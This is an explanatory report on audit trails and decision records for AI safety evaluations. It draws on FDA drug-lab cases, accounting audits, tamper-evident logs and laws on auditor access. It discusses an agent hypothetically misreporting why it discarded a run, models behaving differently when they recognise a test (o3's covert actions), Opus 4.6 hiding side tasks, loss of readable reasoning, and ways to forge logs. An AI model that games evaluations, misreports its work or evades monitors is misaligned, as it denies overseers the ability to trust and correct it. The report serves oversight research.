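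Reasoning text can be useful even if it doesn't describe everything that happened inside the model, because a monitor that looks for sabotage only needs the text to reveal it often enough. Planted hints may also be an unusually hard test, because a model can copy a professor's answer without writing out any steps. When a task is too complicated to do without written steps, the text is part of the work, so it would be harder for a model to leave out the important parts. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) endorses the view that readable reasoning is an excellent tool for monitoring, but that developers have it by luck and could lose it. For example, it might disappear if developers train models against monitors that read the text, or if models start to reason in a form other than words.

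An AI reader also has to understand the text. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three AI models a piece of code, another model's security analysis of it and the correct answer. The jury had to label each analysis as correct, partly correct or incorrect. For one model's analyses, its labels were right 42% of the time, while labelling every analysis "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. Across three models' analyses, the jury labelled only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones as incorrect. A human expert with the same information agreed with the original human labels much more often than the jury did. Test cases for checking an AI reader against human labels should therefore include arguments that sound right but are wrong.

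### Rerunning an agent from a recorded point

If an auditor doubts an agent's stated reason for a decision, she can rerun the agent from just before the decision with one thing changed and see whether it decides differently, which she couldn't do with a person. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos 5.

A single rerun isn't enough, because agents vary from run to run. In another part of their protocol, Ning and colleagues started 30 pairs of agents from the same point. One agent in each pair received real measurements and the other received neutral messages with no information. With real measurements, only 9 of 30 agents reached the original agent's level on the yacht task, and 16 of 30 did so on a second task that used radar data. The original transcript showed that the process could succeed, but not how often it would.

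Suppose an agent analysing an evaluation discarded a run after seeing its score and wrote that the test environment had been unstable. The auditor could start 100 copies of the agent from just before that decision, showing half of them the real score and the other half a score more favourable to the company. If 30 of the 50 copies shown the real score discard the run and only 10 of the others do, the real score raised the discard rate by 40 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 22 to 58. The auditor would then know that the score affects this decision, even if every copy blames the test environment. She still couldn't be sure that the real score caused the original decision, since 10 copies discarded the run even with the favourable score.

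This test requires more than a list of the agent's actions. The auditor needs the agent's files, instructions and earlier messages as they stood at that moment, and any web pages it had read, which Ning and colleagues save exactly as the agent received them. She also needs the same version of the model. Balaji and colleagues found that a model's name can later point to a newer version, so they now record the exact version at every call. The substitute score must also be consistent with the other files the agent can see, or the copies may respond to the inconsistency instead of the score.

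## Audit trails in drug laboratories and accounting firms

An auditor can restart an agent from a recorded point only if the recording is complete and unaltered. Regulators of drug laboratories and accounting firms also need complete, unaltered records, since they usually arrive after the work is over and the people they inspect made most of the records.

### Keeping every result

Before releasing a batch of a drug, a manufacturer tests whether samples meet a specification, such as containing between 90% and 110% of the amount of active ingredient stated on the label. Many of these tests use chromatography, in which a machine separates a sample into its ingredients and draws a chart, called a chromatogram, with a peak for each one. The size of a peak indicates how much of that ingredient the sample contains.

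The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects the records of these tests. FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) explains what it expects of them (CGMP stands for current good manufacturing practice). FDA defines an audit trail as a secure, computer-generated, time-stamped record that lets a reader reconstruct how someone created, changed or deleted data. For a chromatography run, the trail should include the user's name, the date and time, the settings used to measure the peaks, and details of any reprocessing. FDA also wants a written justification for any reprocessing, because an analyst can redraw the baseline under a peak to make it look larger or smaller.

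The binding rules are federal regulations, which the US government publishes online in the eCFR. They require laboratory records to include complete data from all the tests needed to show that a drug meets its specification. A second person must review the original records, and the company must investigate every failure in writing. FDA's guidance adds practical detail:

- Software should save the data after every injection of a sample into the machine, not at the end of a series, and should record aborted injections.
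- The company keeps a result even if an investigation shows it to be invalid, together with the investigation report.
- Every analyst has a personal login, and the people who can change files and settings are not the ones responsible for the content of the records.
- Whoever reviews the test results also reviews the audit trail, and just as often.

Inspect's history of changes to a log would not meet these standards, because users can bypass it.

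FDA also expects companies to review their audit trails. Its *Adamson Analytical Laboratories Inc* (2021), a warning letter to a testing laboratory, rejects a plan to review only a subset of audit trails, because the regulations require reviewing the data before a batch goes out. A similar rule for AI evaluations would have to let software do most of the reviewing.

### Testing into compliance

A laboratory can keep perfect records of the tests it reports and still mislead people by repeating a test until it passes. FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) calls it "testing into compliance" when a company disregards the failures without scientific justification and relies on the pass. A batch with a one-in-five chance of passing each test has about a two-in-three chance of passing at least once in five tests.

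FDA allows retesting, since a failure can come from a faulty instrument or a mistake in diluting the sample. It wants companies to set the maximum number of retests in advance and not change it based on the results. If the investigation finds no laboratory error, the company has to report the failures along with the passes and consider all of them when it decides whether to release the batch.

FDA gives three examples with a specification of 90% to 110%. The last average is calculated from its figures:

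| First result | Later results | Average | FDA's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89% | 90%, 91% | 90% | The retests tend to confirm the failure |
| 80% | 85%, 105% | 90% | The results vary so much that they may be unreliable |
| 89.5% | Seven between 98.8% and 99.1% | 97.8% | The company might release the batch after a full investigation |

The first two averages are identical and technically pass, which is why FDA wants to see the individual results. In the third example, nobody has found why the first test failed. FDA would still accept a release if production had gone normally, the process had a good history, and other tests of the batch agreed with the seven passes. The 89.5% result stays in the record, so an inspector can disagree with the decision to release the batch.

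FDA also tells analysts not to finish a test they already expect to throw out. An analyst who spills part of a sample should write that down immediately. If she finishes the test first, she can blame the spill for a bad result and ignore it after a good one. The same rule would suit an evaluator who notices halfway through a run that the grader is broken, because a note written before the score appears is much better evidence than one written afterwards.

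A safety evaluation can legitimately allow repeated attempts, as Google DeepMind's cybersecurity test does. The equivalent of testing into compliance would be rerunning a whole evaluation until the model scored below an alert threshold, then reporting only that run.

### The injections Ava did not report

FDA's *Ava Inc* (2026) is a warning letter to a drug manufacturer in Willowbrook, Illinois, which FDA inspected in October 2025. Analysts there regularly made "trial injections", supposedly to check that a machine was ready. They used samples of the actual product, so each trial also produced a result for the drug.

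In one case, an analyst measured the content of a solution during production:

1. The first trial injection gave a result above the specification.
2. The analyst made a second trial injection. FDA removed the figures from the public letter, but its wording implies that this one failed too.
3. The analyst repeated the test and got a result within the specification.
4. The company reported the third result. It neither reported nor investigated the failures.

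The laboratory notebook had no record of how the analyst had prepared the failing samples. Inspectors found out about the trials from chromatograms stored under the machine location that analysts used for them. For some tests of active ingredients, the company hadn't saved the chromatograms in its testing system either. Inspectors found those trials in the machine's activity log, which listed each time the instrument had run a sample from the trial location. The entries covered almost two years.

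FDA concluded that Ava generally reported trial injections that passed and disregarded those that failed or looked less favourable. In another case, both the trial and the repeat passed, and the company reported the better one. A consistent preference for the better result is hard to explain if the trial injections were only equipment checks, though a single such choice might have an innocent explanation.

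Ava replied that the operator had broken company procedure by not recording the trial or telling a supervisor. But in its written procedure for gas chromatography, Ava required a trial injection and stated that the result was "only for information purposes" and not part of the raw data. Staff who followed that instruction would have routinely left the trials out of the record.

An AI laboratory could make the same mistake with pilot runs. Evaluators need to check that their software works before they start, and after seeing a run's score, they could easily decide that it was "only a pilot". FDA's remedy is to check the machine with a standard solution, or at least a well-characterised sample from a different batch, so that the check can't produce a result for the batch under test. Evaluators could test their software on an older model or on practice tasks that won't count. If they have to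 use the real model on the real tasks, they should label the run as a pilot before it starts and keep its log.

Inspectors also found that Ava's usage log recorded drug tests on an infrared instrument between 23 and 30 September 2025, but the instrument's audit trail showed no activity in that period. An analyst said the system often crashed, which might explain the gap, but the tests may also never have taken place. FDA didn't choose between these explanations, and criticised Ava for failing to analyse the effects of the crashes.

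The inspectors found both problems because two records of the same work disagreed. They also found deleted test sequences in a computer's recycle bin. Analysts shared a username and password on one type of equipment and could delete data, so even a complete audit trail might not have identified who did what.

Under US law, a drug counts as "adulterated" if the company's methods break the manufacturing rules, so FDA did not have to show that any batch was harmful. FDA asked Ava for an independent review of all trial injections from the previous five years, but that review can cover only the trials that left some record.

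### A file that a stranger can follow

Accounting firms check whether companies' financial statements are fair, and they keep working papers that document what they examined and why they reached their conclusions. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of listed companies, and its *AS 1215* sets the rules for these papers.

Above all, an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job must be able to tell from the file what the team did, when and how extensively, what evidence it found, and what it concluded. The file must also show who did each piece of work, who reviewed it, and when. The PCAOB assumes that this auditor knows how audits work and has studied the company's industry.

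Some of the more specific rules would suit a decision log for safety evaluations:

- **Selection.** A team that checks a sample of documents records how it chose them. PCAOB's example is a sample of every 40th invoice, starting with number 452.
- **Contrary evidence.** The file must include important information that contradicts the final conclusion, and records of how the team resolved differences of judgement.
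- **Dissent.** A team member who disagrees with the final conclusion on a significant matter should document the disagreement.
- **Judgement.** The more judgement a task requires, the more documentation it needs.
- **Memory.** If the file doesn't show that the team did the work, an oral explanation isn't enough. It can only clarify other written evidence.

Under these rules, Anthropic would have had to keep the five survey answers that contradicted its February 2026 conclusion. The rule on judgement is harder to follow because it requires the most documentation for impressions like the Responsible Scaling Officer's, which are the hardest to write down.

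An experienced reader may fully understand a decision and still think it was wrong. The standard makes it possible to criticise an audit, but doesn't guarantee that the audit was done well.

A team must finish its work and reviews before it releases its report, then assemble the final file within 14 days. After that, nobody may delete anything from the file. People can still add documents if they record the date, the preparer's name and the reason for each addition. The firm keeps the file for seven years.

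Accounting firms used to have 45 days to assemble their final audit documentation, according to the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal. The new 14-day limit already applies to firms that issued audit reports on more than 100 companies in 2024. For smaller firms, it covers financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so most will first have to meet it in early 2027. Bramwell reports in *New PCAOB Rules Would Push Auditors to Assemble Final Documentation More Quickly* that the change leaves less time for improper alterations and that electronic papers take less time to assemble.

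People can still alter records after a deadline. Compliance Week's *Hay & Watson loses PCAOB registration over altered audit docs* describes a firm whose staff followed instructions to alter and backdate papers months after the deadline and shortly before an inspection. The firm then gave the papers to the inspectors without disclosing the changes.

### Backdated sign-offs at Deloitte Canada

Auditors sign off each working paper when they finish or review it. Until November 2016, Deloitte Canada's software let them choose the sign-off date. The firm then changed the software to take the date from the clock on the auditor's computer.

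According to the *Settlement Agreement*, a disciplinary document from Ontario's accounting regulator, CPA Ontario, some staff at Deloitte's national office realised that people could get round the new control by changing the clock. They looked for a way to prevent or detect such changes and concluded that there was none. They considered explicitly telling auditors not to change the clock, but decided against it because a warning might spread the idea.

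Auditors still found the method, and at least 35 people in Ontario, including students, managers and partners, used it to backdate sign-offs between November 2016 and May 2018. The firm identified 930 instances in 39 audits. More than half occurred after the firm had issued its audit report, and the new date was usually on or before the date of the report.

CPAB's *Order* (2021), from Canada's national audit regulator, reports that the backdating was often prompted by a Deloitte program that searched a file for missing sign-offs and inconsistent dates, such as a reviewer who had apparently signed before the person whose work she was reviewing. A team member would run the program and then ask colleagues to fill the gaps with earlier dates.

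The auditors could have signed late honestly, because the rules allowed them to use the real date and add a note saying when the work was done. Auditors later told investigators that they had wanted to avoid the inconvenience of writing these notes. An evaluation team under pressure to produce a complete log might do the same, so late entries should be easy to make and accepted as normal, provided that people mark them as late.

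#### How it came to light

Two Ontario partners learned of the practice in early 2017 and told their own teams it was unacceptable, but didn't inform the firm's leaders. In February 2018, a partner raised a concern about backdating at an office in another province. The firm blocked changes to computer clocks in early March, though at least one partner managed to continue until May. It then hired outside lawyers to investigate and reported the matter to the regulators.

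The software hadn't revealed the problem, and the computers' event logs were of limited use to the investigators. They recorded clock changes but went back six months at most, so they missed much of the period. They showed how long a clock had been wrong, in some cases up to two hours, but not what the auditor had done before changing it. An auditor could have worked for hours after the report came out and then set the clock back for a minute to sign.

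The investigators found most of the cases by reviewing about 83,000 emails. They could have missed people who backdated without writing to anyone about it, and CPA Ontario concluded that nobody could determine the full extent of the practice.

Deloitte accepted its auditors' explanation that they had been trying to show when they had really done the work, and said they had "tried to do the right thing but in the wrong way". CPA Ontario's investigators found that many of the chosen dates did not match when the auditors had completed the work. The auditors may have misremembered rather than meant to deceive anyone, but the false dates had destroyed the best evidence of which it was. Deloitte also told the regulator that the quality of its audits had not suffered, although its reviewers had not rated the significance of the affected sign-off in 731 of the 930 instances.

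#### The penalties

Three regulators acted, each on the audits it oversaw. According to the American order, quoted in Going Concern's *Deloitte Canada Fined $350,000 By the PCAOB For Fudging Audit Workpapers*, some auditors also deleted and replaced sign-offs to put them in the right sequence. CPA Ontario (2023) announced the last and largest penalty five years after the practice ended.

| Regulator | Date | Audits covered | Payment |
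|---|---|---|---|
| PCAOB | September 2021 | At least six audits and two quarterly reviews | US$350,000 penalty |
| CPAB | September 2021 | Work for 29 publicly reporting clients | C$100,000 for costs |
| CPA Ontario | October 2023 | At least 39 audits | C$900,000 fine and C$695,000 for costs |

The PCAOB and CPAB also publicly censured Deloitte and required extra training. The firm neither admitted nor denied their findings, but it did admit breaking Ontario's professional code. It had already disciplined twelve partners and twelve employees.

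Ofni Systems, a vendor, reproduces an FDA letter about drug laboratory analysts who set back the clocks on their chromatography machines, repeated tests, and overwrote or deleted the first results. The audit trail showed the changes to the clock, but the original results were gone. An evaluation log should take its times from a server that the evaluators can't adjust.

### How a tamper-evident log works

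Deloitte's software relied on a control that users could bypass without leaving a lasting trace. A tamper-evident log exposes later changes by giving each entry a fingerprint, a short code computed from the entry and the previous entry's fingerprint. The team periodically deposits the latest fingerprint with an outside party.

For example, a simple rule is to multiply the previous fingerprint by 31, add the new entry, and keep the last three digits. Suppose the starting fingerprint is 500, and a team runs a test of 12 challenges three times and logs how many the model solves each time.

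| Entry | Challenges solved | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 31 × 500 + 7 = 15,507 | 507 |
| 2 | 11 | 31 × 507 + 11 = 15,728 | 728 |
| 3 | 8 | 31 × 728 + 8 = 22,576 | 576 |

The team sends the last fingerprint, 576, to an outside auditor. Later, someone changes the second score from 11 to 8 to bring it below an alert threshold of 9. When the auditor repeats the calculation for that entry, she gets 31 × 507 + 8 = 15,725, whose last three digits are 725. The fingerprint in the log is 728, so it no longer matches the entry.

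A more careful forger would also replace the fingerprints. The second would become 725 and the third 483, because 31 × 725 + 8 = 22,483. The log would then be consistent, and nobody could detect the change from the log alone. But the auditor holds 576, not 483, so she knows that someone has changed the log. If the team had also lodged the first two fingerprints, she could tell that the first entry was intact and the change began with the second.

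The outside copy also reveals deletions. If somebody removes the third entry, the first two still form a valid log, but that log ends in 728, which doesn't match the outside copy.

This rule is too simple for real use. The forger could keep 725 as the second fingerprint and change the third entry to 101, which brings the last fingerprint back to 576. A score of 101 out of 12 would be obviously wrong, but a forger could find a more plausible substitute if the entries were longer. Real systems use a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which computes the fingerprint from the entire entry, including its text, author and time. Nobody knows a practical way to find a different entry with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

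A company could give its log's fingerprints to an outside party such as a regulator, or even publish them, without revealing the test results in the log. Someone could easily guess a short entry, such as a single score, and check the guess against the fingerprint, so the company should add a long random number to each entry before computing the fingerprint.

### Errors that a valid log can contain

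Suppose the model solves 11 challenges and the evaluator enters 8. The fingerprint is computed from the 8, so every later check will succeed. Similarly, if Deloitte had kept such a log on its auditors' computers, the log would have computed valid fingerprints from false dates. To catch a false entry, the auditor has to compare it with other evidence, such as the run log or the transcript.

The method also can't establish exactly when someone wrote an entry. Suppose a team lodges a fingerprint every Friday afternoon. On Thursday, after seeing disappointing results, an evaluator writes that the team always planned to stop after ten attempts, and dates the entry Monday. She can recompute all the fingerprints since the previous Friday, and they will match the one the team lodges the next day. The outside copy proves only that the entry existed by the time the team lodged that fingerprint. If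 a decision should come before the results, the team needs to lodge a fingerprint of it before the run starts.

If Deloitte had lodged a fingerprint of each file when it issued the audit report, it would have exposed much of the backdating. Any sign-off added later would have been missing from the fingerprinted version, whatever date it carried. Detecting sign-offs backdated before the report came out would have required earlier fingerprints too.

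If analysts never enter a piece of work in a log, its absence leaves no gap in the sequence of entries. Ava's analysts could have kept their notebooks in a tamper-evident log, and the trial injections would still have been missing. The inspectors found the injections because the machines recorded them automatically. An auditor of AI evaluations could look for a similar second record, such as the company's server count of requests to the model under test. If the servers handled 5,000 attempts and the run logs contain 4,000, someone has to account for the other 1,000. The comparison fails if the same people can edit both records, or if they run the model on a machine that keeps neither.

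### Certifying what a computer ran

Some researchers want to produce evidence about a test by running it in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor designed to keep out even the machine's owner. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. Someone elsewhere can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the software they expected. If the software also fingerprints the model, the test questions and the results, the signed record links a particular score to a particular model and test.

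In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) proposed using such environments for AI safety benchmarks and built a prototype that tested Meta's Llama 3.1. Their design also allows a test to run inside the protected environment without either side seeing the other's material. This is useful because a company may not want to hand its model to an auditor, and the auditor may not want the company to see the test questions in advance.

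Such a certificate would be much stronger evidence than an ordinary run log that the company could have edited. It would rule out some substitutions, such as testing a safer version of the model than the one named in the report. But it is reliable only if the chip's key stays secret, because anyone who extracted the key could sign false certificates. It also covers only what happens inside the environment. If an agent searches the web during the test, the certificate can include the pages the agent received but can't show that they were genuine.

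A company could still run a certified test twenty times and publish only the most favorable result, and each certificate would be valid. To prevent this, the auditor could issue a numbered permit for each run and require the company to return a certificate or an explanation for every number. The FDA similarly recommends that laboratories using paper records issue numbered blank forms and account for all of them. Even with permits, the certificates would not record why the team chose that test, scaffold or number of attempts.

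## What outside auditors of AI companies can see

FDA inspectors could search the machines of Ava, the drug manufacturer, because US law gives them access. But outside reviewers of AI companies mostly see what the company agrees to show them. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 set out what these reviewers should see, and new laws require companies to keep some of it.

### Four levels of assurance

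*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues) defines an audit as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims", plus an evaluation of the company's systems and practices against relevant standards. The definition requires the auditor to have deep, secure access to non-public information, so testing only the public version of a model doesn't count as auditing the company.

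One reason to audit the whole company is that a correct finding about one model can still mislead. A developer usually has many versions of its models, including research models and versions for particular customers. An auditor could find the main product well controlled and never hear of a riskier model that staff use internally.

The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Duration | Records, staff and decisions open to the auditor | What the auditor could still miss |
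|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Some non-public information about one system and related decisions, written statements from the company, interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Decision records, release checklists, samples of testing logs, past incidents, interviews across departments | Problems in areas outside the sample, sophisticated fraud |
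| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any system, process or decision, all relevant staff, internal messages about safety | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, for several independent teams, with tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 now for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They say the top two levels aren't yet feasible. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon, but they marked both dates as uncertain. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

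The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 most increases what an auditor can learn about past decisions. At AAL-1, she largely takes the company's word. If she were reviewing Anthropic's February survey, she might get only the summary, "0 of 16". At AAL-2, she could ask for the original answers and interview the people who changed them. She would also rerun a sample of the company's evaluations, and Brundage and colleagues expect this level to expose cherry-picked results. That seems optimistic if the company draws up the list of runs she samples from, because AAL-2 assumes the company isn't actively deceiving her.

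At AAL-3, auditors would review major decisions as the company makes them. This comes closest to process tracing, since they would see for themselves whether a team chose its scoring rule before or after the results came in. At the lower levels, they have to reconstruct the order from the company's records.

Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, and those organisations could gain work if audits became standard. The paper does address auditors' incentives, recommending that payment never depend on the findings and calling for research into alternatives to having companies choose and pay their auditors. If a company refuses access without a good reason, it recommends that the auditor draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors may do.

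### Where decision records fit

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose a taxonomy to fill the gap. They separate access to the model, information about the model, and time. Access to the model ranges from sending it questions ("black-box") to inspecting and changing its internal workings ("white-box"). Information about a company's own evaluations comes at three levels:

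| Disclosure | What the outside evaluator receives |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Statements about the company's runs, including conflicting results and elicitation techniques |
| Substantial | The methods, how often the company ran the tests, sample sizes and confidence intervals |
| Comprehensive | Full internal reports with methods, thresholds and results, transcripts of attempts to break the model, and analyses of how well safeguards work |

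No level includes decision records. A full internal report would include the final threshold, but it might omit that the team had changed it, or whether results had already come in when they did. For training data, the comprehensive level includes the criteria for what the company kept and excluded. Similar criteria for evaluation runs would cover which runs the company kept and excluded, one of the choices an auditor most needs to check.

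At the minimal level of access, auditors may see very little. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI once gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such a statement is useful if true, but it gives the evaluator nothing to check it against.

Brundage and colleagues list decision logs in an appendix on sources of information, grouped with approval emails, request tickets and escalation threads as records of how a company is run. An evaluator contracted only to test a model might therefore never ask for the logs. A governance specialist might get them but not know whether ten attempts at a hacking challenge were enough. The audit team would need someone with each kind of expertise to read the same logs.

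Outside auditors would also need time. According to Charnock and colleagues, the EU Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. They point out that extra information is much less useful when evaluators don't have time to use it. This would clearly apply to a log of several hundred decisions.

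### Auditors inside the company

Internal auditors check a company's own controls and report to its board instead of to the managers whose work they examine. They are supposed to have unrestricted access to records and staff. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, sort what they would need into four types:

- **Structural:** organisation charts, policies and board minutes, with a low security risk.
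- **Procedural:** internal procedures, system documentation and evaluation methods, with a moderate risk.
- **Operational:** interviews, walkthroughs, incident records and internal messages, with a medium to high risk.
- **Technical:** model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), logs, evaluation results and details of infrastructure, with the highest risk.

A decision log would mostly count as operational information, because it shows how staff applied the procedures. Gomez and colleagues argue that without this information, auditors can judge whether a control is well designed but not whether it works. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX: Boeing had written procedures, but audits of its operations found that people systematically failed to follow them.

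Companies usually audit high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major frontier models come out about every 110 days, so three releases could pass between annual audits. They suggest adding quick reviews of six to eight weeks after incidents or unexpected changes, as well as continuous automated checks.

Brundage and colleagues don't consider internal audit independent enough on its own, understandably, because internal auditors work for the company whose release is at stake. But internal auditors could check that a team is keeping its log while the evaluation is still running, which an outsider who arrives months later can't do. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed arrangement, in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in outside specialists. The EU Code already requires signatories to assign responsibility for assessing their risk management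 and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but they can choose who does the work.

### The developers' case for sharing less

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for companies that develop frontier models. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three uses for outside assessors: confirming a developer's own findings, testing the model with different methods, and supplying expertise the developer lacks. It supports outside assessment "where appropriate", as a complement to internal work. It recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting intellectual property such as training data and model weights.

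Confirmation is the use of outside assessment most relevant to a decision trail. The assessor may rerun important tests, review the methods, or examine how the company reasoned from its results to its conclusion. The Forum tells assessors to watch for companies that select supportive data and dismiss contradictory findings. It also acknowledges that each approach has limits. An exact rerun may require a nearly identical model and full documentation of the prompts and scoring rules, which are often hard to provide. Documents show how a system is meant to work, which may differ from how it works in practice.

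The "minimum necessary" principle is sensible for model weights, since an auditor can often test a model without holding a copy. It works less well for records of analysts' decisions. An auditor can't tell whether a discarded run matters until she knows it exists, so a company that decides in advance which runs she needs to see makes part of her judgement for her. A compromise would be to give her a complete list of runs and decisions, with little detail, and let her choose which entries to see in full.

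#### Security

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) wrote the report *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. They consulted 39 experts and had financial or other support from Google. They identify seven security risks: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, manipulation of the model, bypassing of its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen login details, and access that continues after the evaluation ends.

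Someone could misuse a decision log to cause harm, even though they couldn't copy a model from it. An entry explaining which scaffold doubled a model's success at cyberattacks is close to a set of instructions, and an attacker could use a note about a weak safeguard to decide where to start. Hurel and colleagues recommend limiting each person's access to what they need and setting a date when it ends. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work at the company's offices or on monitored devices, and that only some of the team see the most sensitive material. These precautions suit a log well because an auditor can usually do her job by reading it on site.

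#### The evaluators' case for deeper access

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, argues that outside evaluators should by default get access equivalent to that of the company's own evaluators. Its main reason is evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises a test and may behave differently because of it. When Apollo, in a project with OpenAI, removed speculation about being tested from the o3 model's written reasoning, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%.

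A perfect record of the analysts' choices wouldn't have revealed this effect, because the problem lay in the model's behaviour. Finding it required editing the model's reasoning, which ordinary access doesn't allow. Auditors also need records, because they couldn't tell from access to the model alone that a team had dropped a run with unwelcome results.

### What the law requires companies to keep

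Two American state laws and the EU Code cover records of safety evaluations. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary from the law firm Wiley. The New York State Senate's online code lists the act's effective date as 1 January 2027. The EU Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

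| | California and New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and results | Published summaries of risk assessments and their results | Detailed descriptions of evaluations, including strategies and results |
| Choices | No specific duty | Key decisions in risk assessment, and reasons for some choices of method |
| Retention | Five years, for information removed from published documents | At least ten years after release, for the descriptions of evaluations |
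| Who may see it | The public sees the summaries, and a state office receives confidential summaries about internal use | The EU's AI Office, on request |

#### New York and California

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model. The summaries must include "the results of the assessments" and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must describe and justify the cuts and "retain the unredacted information for five years".

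The five-year rule covers only what a company cuts from a document it publishes. If a team never mentions a discarded run, there is nothing to redact, so the rule doesn't require the company to keep it. The Act also gives outside auditors no right to read what the company has kept. Every three months, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services normally receives a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models. These summaries are exempt from the state's freedom of information law.

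Large developers must also publish a framework that describes how they set thresholds and how they review assessments when deciding whether to release a model. The framework covers the general procedure, but developers don't have to record how a team applied it to a particular model.

The Act may still encourage companies to keep better records. If a large developer breaks its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about risk, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The ban on such statements exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A dated log of the reasons for a conclusion would be useful evidence that a statement met that standard, although it could also help the attorney general show that it didn't.

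As introduced, New York's RAISE Act would have required large developers to hire outside auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but legislators removed that requirement. The version signed in December 2025 required developers to keep testing records for as long as a model was in use plus five years, according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*. The March amendment replaced that text with a version that has no equivalent rule for testing records.

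California's law has much the same gap. In *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the two states' required frameworks and transparency reports as identical.

#### The EU Code

Of the three, only the EU Code includes a commitment to record choices. In the version published in July 2025, companies agree to keep track of the key decisions in their assessment of the most serious risks. They must also be able to justify choosing any particular method they rely on to comply with the Code.

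The Code still requires much less than a decision log. The company judges which decisions are "key", and it doesn't have to keep the information in one place, so it can compile the material when the AI Office asks. The Code doesn't require time stamps or a list of rejected options. A company could follow it and still be unable to show whether its staff set a scoring rule before or after they saw the scores. Outside evaluators and the public have no right to see these records.

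### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

Some companies have shown outsiders more than the law requires. In October 2025, METR reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model's own actions contribute to a later catastrophe (METR, 2025). Anthropic provided redacted and unredacted drafts and gave further evidence in writing and in conversation. Gomez and colleagues add that Anthropic filled in a structured checklist, which helped METR judge where the evidence was strong or limited. Both the report and the review went through several revisions as a result.

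METR reviewed the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists the non-public evidence it received:

- a version of the report that included five passages missing from the public one;
- a draft of a critical review by an internal Anthropic team;
- answers to more than two dozen questions.

Anthropic had redacted four of the five passages to protect intellectual property and the fifth for public safety. METR thought one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. It found all five redactions reasonable, but thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside. The redacted material did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

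Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. When METR asked questions, Anthropic said privately that these experiments had methodological problems, which a reader of the original report would have had no reason to suspect, and that the model probably performed worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

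In another case, Anthropic had scanned its training environments for any that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR in private correspondence that the scan had failed for 4% of them and that people had done a basic check of those instead. METR then downgraded its criticism from significant to minor. A decision log would contain facts like these. Asking the company works well when a reviewer knows what to ask and the company answers candidly, but two dozen questions can't cover every choice behind a long report.

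METR couldn't confirm some of Anthropic's claims about Opus 4.6. It was uncertain whether the model could hide harmful goals from Anthropic's tests. Anthropic had also argued that the model was too similar to its predecessor to have become dramatically less safe. METR, which had private information about the changes in training, considered them too large for the earlier model's good behaviour to offer much reassurance, and it wanted experiments to support Anthropic's argument. METR (2026) nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible", partly because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

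This review probably falls between the first two levels of the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose. METR read internal documents and had its own measurements of the model's abilities, but it relied on Anthropic's account of most internal experiments.

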